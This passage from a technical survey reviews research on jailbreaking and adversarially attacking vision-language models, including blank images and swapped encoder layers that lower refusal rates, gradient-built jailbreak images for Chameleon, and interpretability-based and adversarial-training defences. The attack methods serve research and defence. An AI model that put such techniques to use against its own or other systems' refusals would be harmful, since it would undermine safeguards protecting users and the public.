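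Whether a blank image raises or lowers refusals depends on the model. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, refusals of harmful requests fell from 93.9 to 67.9 per cent on MiMo-VL and from 61.1 to 29.2 per cent on one version of LLaVA, but rose from 87.0 to 95.6 per cent on another. In three of five models, the signal linked to refusal had already shifted at the last input token, before the answer began. On MiMo-VL, this shift predicted about twice the drop that occurred, so other parts of the computation must also affect refusals.

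In some models, refusal seems to depend mainly on the text rather than the picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models with openly harmful text, and five refused more than 90 per cent of the time whether the picture was harmful, blank or absent. When the text was harmless and the picture was harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26 per cent of the time.

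When a model does react, the most likely cause is how its language model learned to respond to image vectors in general. The encoder still matters because it produces those vectors, but no adversarial change or misleading content is involved.

### Taking vectors from a different encoder layer

Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, changed the encoder's output without changing the picture. LLaVA-1.5 normally takes its image vectors from the second-to-last of the encoder's 24 layers. The researchers took them from other layers, passed them through the same projector, and paired harmless pictures with harmful questions. The table gives average attack success rates (%) for three sets of requests, and accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions.

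| Encoder layers | Custom requests | RedTeam2K requests | AdvBench requests | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 | 53.8 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| 9–16 | 70.0 | 49.3 | 53.5 | 47.3 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 51.2 | 74.1 |

The choice of layer therefore affects refusal, even though the typed request and every weight stay the same. The differences are large on the custom requests but small on RedTeam2K. The rates for the earliest layers may overstate the harm. In one example, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave no instructions, and the judge still marked the answer unsafe.

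In the main text, Bachu and colleagues explain these results by saying that the language model was never trained on vectors from these layers and that its refusals don't extend to them. This is a better explanation than the abstract's description of an uneven distribution of harmful information across the encoder, because the pictures were harmless. The low VQAv2 accuracy for the early layers also shows that the model had trouble using those vectors.

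Their remedy supports this explanation. They kept the encoder and projector frozen and trained the language model to refuse when it received vectors from a chosen layer. The average attack success rate across layers fell from 64.6 to 38.0 per cent on the custom requests and from 50.6 to 10.5 per cent on RedTeam2K, while VQAv2 accuracy fell by only half a point. The language model can therefore learn to refuse despite unfamiliar image vectors, although some attacks still succeeded after this training.

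### Models without a separate encoder

If the encoder were the only cause, models without one should resist image jailbreaks. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues tested this in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024), using Chameleon, a family of Meta models trained from the start on text and images together. Instead of a CLIP-style encoder, Chameleon has a smaller network, the image tokenizer, which turns a picture into 1,024 vectors and replaces each one with an entry from a fixed list. The language model then processes these entries as tokens, as it does words.

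Gradients cannot pass through a choice from a list, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate that step. They used it to prepare an image on ten requests. The image made Chameleon-7B comply with 72.5 per cent of 80 new requests, compared with 2.5 per cent without an attack and 50.0 per cent with a computed text attack.

The 72.5 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to the unmodified model. In a separate test with one picture per request, pictures made with the same kind of approximation succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time while the approximation was in place, but never with the normal tokenizer. Pictures made with a second kind of approximation succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests with the normal tokenizer, so this lower figure is better evidence that Chameleon itself is vulnerable.

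Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the language model's internal activations to block harmful answers, also helped. Rando and colleagues found that, although it was trained only on text attacks, it cut one picture's success rate from 72.5 to 6.3 per cent. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the pictures did not transfer to other models. None worked on the larger Chameleon-30B, and on a LLaVA model they raised the success rate only from 8.8 to 10.0 per cent.

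Chameleon is an imperfect test case because an attacker can still exploit its image tokenizer. Fuyu-8B and EVE come closer to having no encoder, as *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes, but Rando and colleagues did not test them. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) notes that there is still limited safety research on models that both understand and generate images.

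Later work covers models that keep an encoder but connect it more deeply to the language model. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models with a budget of 8/255 and measured how often attacks spoiled correct answers. Attacks on the encoder alone spoiled 45.2 per cent of these answers in the oldest designs and 16.5 per cent in those with the deepest connections, which include Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. The researchers' best whole-model attack spoiled 88.8 and 56.8 per cent respectively. The newer models also differ in training data, so the design may not be the reason for their lower rates. But a tester who attacked only the encoder would miss most of the weakness in the newer models. The test used ordinary questions, so it did not measure effects on refusal.

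### Locating the fault

A tester with a model's weights can look for the fault by comparing the vectors for a clean input and an attacked one after the encoder, after the projector, and at the last input token in the language model. For a perturbed photograph, the clean input is the original. A picture of a written request has no clean original, so the tester can compare its last-token vector with that of the same request typed as text, much as Zou and colleagues used captions.

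The raw distances are not comparable because the vectors have different lengths and scales at each point. Random noise $n$ within the same budget gives a common reference:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\|v_k(x+\delta)-v_k(x)\|}{\|v_k(x+n)-v_k(x)\|}$$

where $v_k$ is the vector at point $k$ and $\delta$ is the perturbation. A value near 1 means that the attack moved the vector no further than noise did. A high value after the encoder and a value near 1 at the last token would mean that the change mostly faded on the way. This can happen, as *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that perturbing the whole encoder may not shift the language model's vectors enough to disrupt its answers.

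Distance doesn't show what information survives, so the tester also needs probes for the picture's content at each point. Probes are also useful inside the language model, where visual detail can be present but hard to read. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect 80 kinds of object from the image vectors at each of the language model's layers. The probes did better at every layer after the researchers removed the main directions along which text vectors vary. Their work concerns descriptions of objects that aren't there, not refusals.

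The tester should measure harmfulness and refusal separately at the last token. The harmful and harmless examples used to train the harmfulness probe need similar pictures and wording, or the probe may learn to recognise which dataset an example came from instead of whether it is harmful. For a jailbreak, the two measurements together suggest whether to look for the failure in the encoder or the language model.

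| Picture content after the encoder | Picture content after the projector | Harm at the last token | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Not readable | Encoder |
| Right | Wrong | Not readable | Projector |
| Right | Right | Not readable | Language model fails to recognise the harm |
| Right | Right | Readable | Language model fails to refuse |
| Wrong | Wrong | Readable | Encoder and language model both contribute |

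The last row would be typical of a perturbed photograph with an openly harmful typed request, whose words reach the language model unchanged.

An intervention can check the diagnosis, but replacing all the attacked encoder vectors with clean ones is uninformative in LLaVA's design. Doing so always brings back the clean answer, because the picture has no other route into the language model. It is more informative to leave the attacked picture in place and correct only the refusal direction at the last token, with a change of the same size in a random direction as a control. If refusal returns only with the real correction, a repair in the language model is enough for that attack.

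Zhang and colleagues tried a broader replacement, restoring the language model's clean activations from the first layer up to a chosen depth and checking whether any depth brought back the correct answer. This worked for 92.2 per cent of spoiled answers in the oldest designs, but only 25.6 per cent in those with the deepest connections. Restoring every layer should bring back the clean answer by construction, so the low figure suggests that the altered picture still reached the computation by a route the method did not block. Testers should confirm that a full replacement works on their model before interpreting a partial one.

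Outsiders can see only a closed model's answers. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses one judge to decide whether an answer shows awareness of the specific hazard and another to decide whether it withholds help. An answer that mentions the hazard but helps anyway suggests that the model recognised the hazard and failed to refuse. An answer that helps without mentioning the hazard is ambiguous, because the model may have recognised it without saying so. Answers alone also cannot show whether a fault lies in the encoder or the projector.

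## Tracing attacks to neurons, heads and features inside the encoder

Comparing vectors after the encoder, after the projector and inside the language model can show that the encoder has misrepresented a picture, but not which parts of the encoder caused the error. To find those parts, researchers inspect single neurons, remove attention heads, split activations into sparse features, and trace circuits, which are chains of features that lead from an input to an output. If an attack depends on only a few parts, a defender may be able to switch them off without retraining the encoder.

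Much of the evidence from these tools is correlational. A neuron that is active on every attacked picture may cause the error, or it may only respond to something the attack adds. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise caution about what the presence of information in a network can prove. Changing only one part of the network gives stronger evidence, as it did for the jailbreak direction, especially if similar changes to random parts have less effect.

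### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's activations. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues searched for the pictures that most strongly activated individual neurons in CLIP. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and rows of dollar signs.

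These neurons may explain why the apple with the "iPod" label fooled CLIP. If a word and an object activate the same neuron, later layers may be unable to distinguish the two. Goh and colleagues also put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. Because they changed the picture rather than manipulating the neuron directly, the dollar signs could also have worked through other parts of the network.

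### Removing the heads that carry written words

Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own weights. A head copies information from some vectors into others, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that copy written words into the class token, the vector that CLIP compares with captions. They studied five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

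They began with correlations. Linear probes on the class token could identify the pictured object a little better at each layer. Probes for a word written over the picture did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and were over 99 per cent accurate at the end. The researchers then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head $h$ by how much of its attention went to the text:

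$$T_h = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t of image $x$ in head $h$. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The probes for written words began to improve rapidly only after those layers.

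A head can attend to text without passing on anything that affects the answer, so Hufe and colleagues changed the attention in the selected heads directly. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and scaled its attention to the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack, and lowering $\alpha$ strengthened it. The picture and the weights stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the heads carry the word into the class token.

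The defence removes the selected heads' contributions to the class token. The selection algorithm goes through the heads from the highest score down and removes a head only if doing so raises accuracy on attacked pictures. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a percentage point, or after skipping ten heads in a row. It removed between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of the heads, depending on the model.

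The table gives the percentage of ImageNet-100 photographs that each model classified correctly, with and without a misleading word. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, on a separate test of reading words.

| Model | Attacked, original | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred | Clean, original | Clean, heads removed | Word reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 | −30.5 |
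| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 | −30.3 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 | −12.2 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 | −13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 | −20.4 |

Removing the heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points and lowered it on clean photographs by at most 0.7 points. The largest drop on other clean pictures was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. The method also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on photographs of objects with misleading notes stuck to them. In a model that classifies skin lesions, written labels cut accuracy on one set of pictures from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4 per cent.

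However, a much simpler defence, which finds text with a text detector and blurs it, gave higher accuracy under attack on all five models and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas removing heads adds no work once the model is ready. Even so, the head-removal experiment is more valuable as evidence of how CLIP processes text in images than as a defence.

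Dyslexify may also do little to protect a model like LLaVA, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. LLaVA reads only the patch tokens, and Dyslexify leaves the heads' contributions to those tokens unchanged, so a word written in the image can still reach the language model. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the defence because, they argue, nobody can compute gradients through a choice of words. But an attacker could try other words, typefaces and positions without gradients.

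### Suppressing sparse features

Single neurons are awkward to edit because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features, most of which are zero for any given input:

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x)\, n_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector, $n_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of $h(x)$ and, in the basic version, penalises the sum of the strengths, so that few features are active at once. Setting $f_j$ to zero removes that feature's term from the reconstruction.

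In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues turned 768 activations in a small CLIP encoder into 49,152 features. To find those related to written words, they compared each feature's average strength on ordinary photographs and on the same photographs with words added. They selected the features that became much stronger, and others with similar directions. They then set these 495 features, about 1 per cent of the total, to zero in the encoder's last layer.

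They compared the results with Defense-Prefix, which leaves the vision encoder unchanged and adds a learned token before each class name in CLIP's text input. The table gives accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading notes.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Sparse features suppressed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
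| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Suppressing the features clearly helped, and it lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by only 0.7 points. But the claim of state-of-the-art performance is weak when the method is used alone. It beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, or about one of the dataset's 110 photographs. The edit also comes too late to affect a model that takes its image vectors from the second-to-last layer, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

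Joseph and colleagues also tested whether suppressing features works better than suppressing neurons. In a task where blond hair misled CLIP about a person's gender, suppressing hair-related features raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. Suppressing neurons chosen in the same way raised it to 78.9 per cent at most.

A feature that looks meaningful may still have little influence. When the researchers strengthened 12,000 features one at a time, only 1,322 changed CLIP's output by more than a set threshold. Features learned from images also respond to less consistent inputs than those learned from text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) scored the consistency of the inputs that activate each feature in Qwen2.5-VL. At one layer, the average score was 0.49 for images and 0.87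 for text. A feature that seemed to represent a park bench also responded to grass, so suppressing a feature can remove more than its label suggests.

### Using sparse features to choose heads

Dyslexify needs pictures with class labels to decide which heads to remove. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, avoid this by training sparse features for each head separately. For a feature $c$ that is active on $N$ pictures, they compute a clarity score, the average similarity between those pictures:

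$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(E(x_i),\, E(x_j)\big)$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures all show similar cats, while a feature for a string of letters scores low because its pictures may have little in common except the letters. The researchers pick the heads whose features have unusually low scores for their layer, then block those heads from passing patch information to the class token.

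A second version does this only when a head's output is much larger than it usually is on clean pictures without text. The table gives average accuracy over five sizes of OpenCLIP.

| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Low-clarity heads, always | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Low-clarity heads, when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

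The clarity score is only correlational, but the gain from editing the heads it selects is causal evidence that many of them carry information about written words. The loss on clean images averaged one point but was 2.9 points in the largest model. Editing only unusual activity reduced that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

### Tracing a circuit

Removing a head or a feature shows that it matters but not how its effect reaches the answer. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole path in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with a SigLIP encoder. They replaced one block of computation in each of the language model's 34 layers with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the block's output from its input using only a few active features.

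For a particular picture and prompt, they then fixed the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at their current values. This makes the model linear around that input, so the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the later feature $t$'s input changes per unit of $s$. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. People draw the larger influences as arrows in a graph, then group features with similar roles by hand.

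The graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, so it needs testing. In one test, the researchers suppressed features for Mars while the model processed a picture of Mars, and switched on features for Earth taken from another graph. The model's output changed to Earth. This is a causal result, but it comes from the model with transcoders in place, and the researchers judged the changes by inspection.

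Yang and colleagues did not trace any attacks. Their closest case is a picture of a six-fingered hand, which the model said had five fingers. Their graph suggested that strong "hand" features activated "five" and outweighed the features for "six". A similar graph could show how an altered embedding leads to a wrong answer. But all these features are in the language model. The researchers studied the encoder only through attention maps, which sometimes failed to highlight the relevant part of the picture. Tracing a perturbation from the pixels onwards would require transcoders inside the encoder too.

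### Two explanations of small perturbations

Researchers could find the parts of the encoder that read words by comparing pictures with and without a visible word. It is less clear what to look for with a computed perturbation, because it contains no visible word or object. Two explanations make different predictions about what researchers would find.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help to predict what the photographs show. A network learns these patterns because they raise its accuracy. The patterns are fragile, so an attacker can add the one for "dog" to a photograph of a cat without making it look like a dog to people.

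The second explanation is about how networks store features. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. If the network needs more features than that, some directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. A later layer that reads feature $j$ from the activations $h$ gets

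$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that networks can also learn to ignore weak signals. This works only while the total interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features in combinations that never occur in ordinary pictures.

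### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores the features "cat", "dog" and "kite" in only two dimensions:

$$v_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \qquad v_{\text{dog}} = (0, 1), \qquad v_{\text{kite}} = (-0.6,\, 0.8)$$

The directions for "cat" and "dog" are at right angles, so they do not interfere. But each unit of "kite" adds 0.8 to the reading for "dog" and subtracts 0.6 from the reading for "cat".

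A picture has strength 1.0 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for "kite", so the network answers "cat". Now let an attacker change each strength by up to 0.2. The best choice is to lower "cat" and raise both of the others. The activations become

$$h = 0.8\,(1,0) + 0.6\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(-0.6,\, 0.8) = (0.68,\; 0.76)$$

| | Cat | Dog | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before the attack | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
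| Strength after the attack | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Reading in two dimensions, before | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| Reading in two dimensions, after | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The evidence for a cat is still stronger than the evidence for a dog, but the network now outputs "dog". With a third dimension, all three directions could be at right angles, so the readings would equal the strengths and the output would still be "cat". The attacker would then have to change each strength by more than 0.30 to succeed, compared with just under 0.18 when there is interference.

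The attacker can shift the balance between "dog" and "cat" most effectively by changing the unrelated "kite" feature. One unit of "kite" moves the balance by 1.4, while one unit of either animal moves it by 1. A real encoder has far more features, so many small overlaps between them can add up, just as small pixel changes do.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation has experimental support. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed photographs to make a network misclassify them, labelled each one with the class it was mistaken for and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of those classes.

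Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested interference on an artificial task in which every input number is known evidence for one class. There are no hidden predictive patterns in such a task, but attacks on networks with too few dimensions still worked. In their linear network, the most effective change to the evidence for class $i$, when the attacker wants to turn class $j$ into class $k$, is

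$$\delta_i \propto v_i\cdot(v_k - v_j)$$

In the example with the kite, this gives −1 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 1.4 for "kite". The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, while random perturbations had a similarity of about 0. Interference is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is the only cause.

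*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as they began to pack features together. The vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Attacks could transfer between models trained on similar data because the networks learn the same fragile patterns, or because they arrange their features with the same overlaps. Both explanations predict transfer, so transfer alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, the transfer rate rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

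A better test would change one factor at a time. Researchers could keep the data the same and widen a layer until its features no longer overlap. Attacks should then become much harder if they rely on interference between features, but stay about as easy if they rely on fragile patterns, which are still in the data. These predictions would be reversed if researchers removed the fragile patterns and kept the overlaps.

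Neither experiment is easy on a real encoder. A wider layer may simply store more features, and nobody has a complete list of the features that CLIP uses. In a related experiment, Stevinson and colleagues put narrow layers into image classifiers and found that attacks had the structure they expected. But a narrower layer can make a network worse in other ways, and the classifiers were much smaller than the encoders in multimodal models.

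The right defence depends on the main cause. If it is fragile patterns, training has to discourage the encoder from using them. If it is interference, deleting the feature that an attack raises may not help much, because the attacker can produce the same reading through other features. The deletion can also disturb useful features that overlap with it.

### Suppressing a patch feature in robots

The closest published test of feature suppression against a computed attack comes from robotics. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The attack was an adversarial patch in the camera view, designed to disrupt those movements.

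The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on clean runs, then switched the patch on and off and looked for the feature that followed it most consistently. They also trained a linear probe to detect the patch. When the probe detects one, the defence subtracts part of the feature from the activations:

$$\tilde h = h - g\,\lambda\, z\, d$$

Here $z$ is the feature's strength, $d$ is its direction and $\lambda$ sets how much to remove. The switch $g$ is 1 when the probe detects a patch and 0 otherwise. Removing only 20 to 30 per cent of the feature gave the best results.

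They tested two models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks, with 500 runs in each main setting. The patch appeared for three or ten short periods, or stayed in view throughout. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed its task.

| Patch | $\pi_{0.5}$, no defence | $\pi_{0.5}$, when detected | $\pi_{0.5}$, always on | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, when detected | SmolVLA, always on |
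|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 19.0 |
| Three periods | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Ten periods | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The largest gain was 6.4 points, on $\pi_{0.5}$ with ten periods. The other gains were between 1 and 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance with 500 runs. When the patch stayed in view, the defence did not help either model. SmolVLA also lost 4.8 points on clean runs.

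The "always on" results show why correlation is a poor guide to what a feature does. The selected feature followed the patch closely, but suppressing it when no patch was present cut $\pi_{0.5}$'s success from 54.4 to 35.2 per cent, so the model evidently uses it for ordinary tasks too. Suppressing some randomly chosen features also improved success under attack, though by less than suppressing the selected one.

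The defence worked far better against an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot gripper. With a detector trained on that picture, success on $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 30.4 to 46.4 per cent for three periods and from 4.4 to 33.6 per cent for ten. A recognisable object may act through a few features and a computed pattern through many. That would fit the interference account, but one patch of each kind on one model is weak evidence. The probe and the suppressed feature are also in the language-model part, so the study doesn't show what the patch did inside the encoder.

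### Robustness training and sparse features

Comparing an encoder with a more robust version could reveal which features an attack exploits, if the two versions use different features. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference. They trained an image classifier further on photographs altered with blur and random noise, then compared sparse features near the end of the network before and after this training. They call the training adversarial fine-tuning, although the alterations were not computed to fool the model.

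The training worked for the type of damage it covered, raising accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9 to as much as 75.3 per cent. But training on blur hardly helped with noise, and vice versa.

For each model, the researchers then measured how similar the sparse features of a clean picture were to those of its damaged copy. The similarities were almost the same before and after the extra training, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the training did not fundamentally change the features. Their measurement does not establish this, because it compares clean and damaged pictures within each model, not the features of one model with those of the other. Both models could show a similarity of 0.8 while using quite different features. The improvement might also come from layers after the point they examined, or from small changes to a few important features that an overall similarity would hide.

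### From written words to perturbations and jailbreaks

Written words are unusually easy to study with these tools. A researcher can see the words, knows which patches they cover and can make matching pictures without them. The same few heads also seem to process words in many different pictures. By contrast, an attacker who computes a perturbation can choose a new combination of features for each picture and compute a new perturbation after a defender edits the encoder.

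Tracing attacks to individual heads works less well beyond written words, even for attacks without computed perturbations. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, switched off CLIP's heads one at a time. Individual heads had large effects on pictures with misleading words, but the researchers found no consistent heads for photographs that are naturally hard to classify or for generated scenes with misleading details. In SigLIP 2, an encoder used in many current multimodal models, no heads stood out on any test. Versions of CLIP hardened by adversarial training did worse than ordinary CLIP on written words, which suggests that vulnerability to written words is at least partly separate from vulnerability to computed perturbations.

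A similar experiment could test whether a bounded perturbation depends on a few heads. The tester would keep the perturbed picture $x+\delta$, restore one head's output to its value on the clean picture $x$, and measure how much of the damage disappears:

$$R_h = 1 - \frac{\|E_h(x+\delta) - E(x)\|}{\|E(x+\delta) - E(x)\|}$$

Here $E_h$ is the encoder's output with head $h$ restored. If a few heads had values near 1 on many pictures, removing them might be a useful defence. The tester would have to compute new perturbations against the edited encoder, since these may work through other heads. If every head had a small value, there would be no small set to remove.

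Removing written words from the patch tokens might stop jailbreaks that put a readable request in the picture, but the model could no longer read receipts, signs or charts properly. Removing the words would probably do little against a harmful request conveyed by symbols, objects or a scene. Computed jailbreaks can also depend on the direction from refusal to compliance, which is in the language model. Neither Dyslexify nor the two sparse-feature studies of CLIP tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, so their gains in classification accuracy aren't evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

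## Making the encoder resist perturbation

Removing heads or features leaves most of the encoder's weights unchanged, so an attacker can look for a perturbation that works through the remaining parts. In adversarial training, developers change the weights by perturbing the training images and training the encoder to give the right output anyway. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) calls this the most common way to harden models of this kind.

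### An inner search and an outer correction

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, $y$ the right output for picture $x$, and $L$ the loss. The inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The outer correction then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture. This makes the old perturbation out of date, so training has to search again for every batch.

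Each search step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a three-step search takes roughly four times as much compute. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds five to ten times more compute.

Because the search only approximates the worst perturbation, testers should use far more steps than the trainers did.

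### TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP

All three methods train the pretrained CLIP encoder further on ImageNet photographs. They differ in the output they train it to produce.

TeCoA, the earliest, uses ImageNet's class labels. Let $E$ be the encoder being trained and $v_k$ CLIP's text embedding for class $k$. For a perturbed photograph of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(E(x+\delta),\,v_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(E(x+\delta),\,v_k)}}$$

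*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses in the loss. It uses only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort how the encoder represents everything else. It also doesn't depend on the embedding's length, so training can change that length arbitrarily, which matters because multimodal models use the embedding without rescaling it.

Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed picture the embedding that the original CLIP, $E_0$, gives the clean one:

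$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so this loss is at least as large as the encoder's error on the clean picture. Reducing the loss therefore also keeps the encoder's output on clean pictures close to CLIP's. A developer can then swap the new encoder into a finished multimodal model without retraining the projector or the language model.

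Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, use cosine similarity instead of squared distance, and compare the clean and perturbed outputs of the encoder being trained:

$$L_{\text{Sim}} = -\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,\overline{E(x)}\big)+\cos\big(E(x),\,\overline{E(x+\delta)}\big)\Big]$$

The bar marks an output that training treats as a constant, which helps stop the encoder from reaching perfect similarity by giving every picture the same embedding. Hossain and Imteaj object that FARE's squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning, but FARE measures distance between embeddings, not pixels. Their own formula has no term for the original CLIP, so Sim-CLIP stays near it only because training starts from CLIP's weights and is brief. Nothing fixes the length of the embedding.

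Schlarmann and colleagues put TeCoA and FARE encoders, both trained at 4/255, into LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed nothing else. The table gives scores on clean images and on images attacked at 4/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | Attacked | VQAv2, clean | Attacked | TextVQA, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
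| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. Under attack the two are close, and TeCoA is slightly ahead on VQAv2. The TeCoA compared here is also better than the original, which was trained at 1/255 with a two-step search, as *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes.

Both encoders did much better against attacks that try to force one exact sentence. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with ordinary CLIP, but none succeeded with either hardened encoder, even after 10,000 steps. The protection was weaker when Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 16/255. In 60 attempts per model, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time with FARE and 27 per cent with TeCoA.

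Sim-CLIP's advantage over FARE is doubtful. Hossain and Imteaj report COCO scores of 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE at 4/255. But LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still scored 13.5 in their test, so their attack was probably weaker than the one used for the table above. When Malik and colleagues retrained both encoders and applied a strong attack at 8/255, FARE was slightly ahead on average, scoring 13.0 on captions to Sim-CLIP's 11.2.

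### Why closeness to CLIP limits robustness

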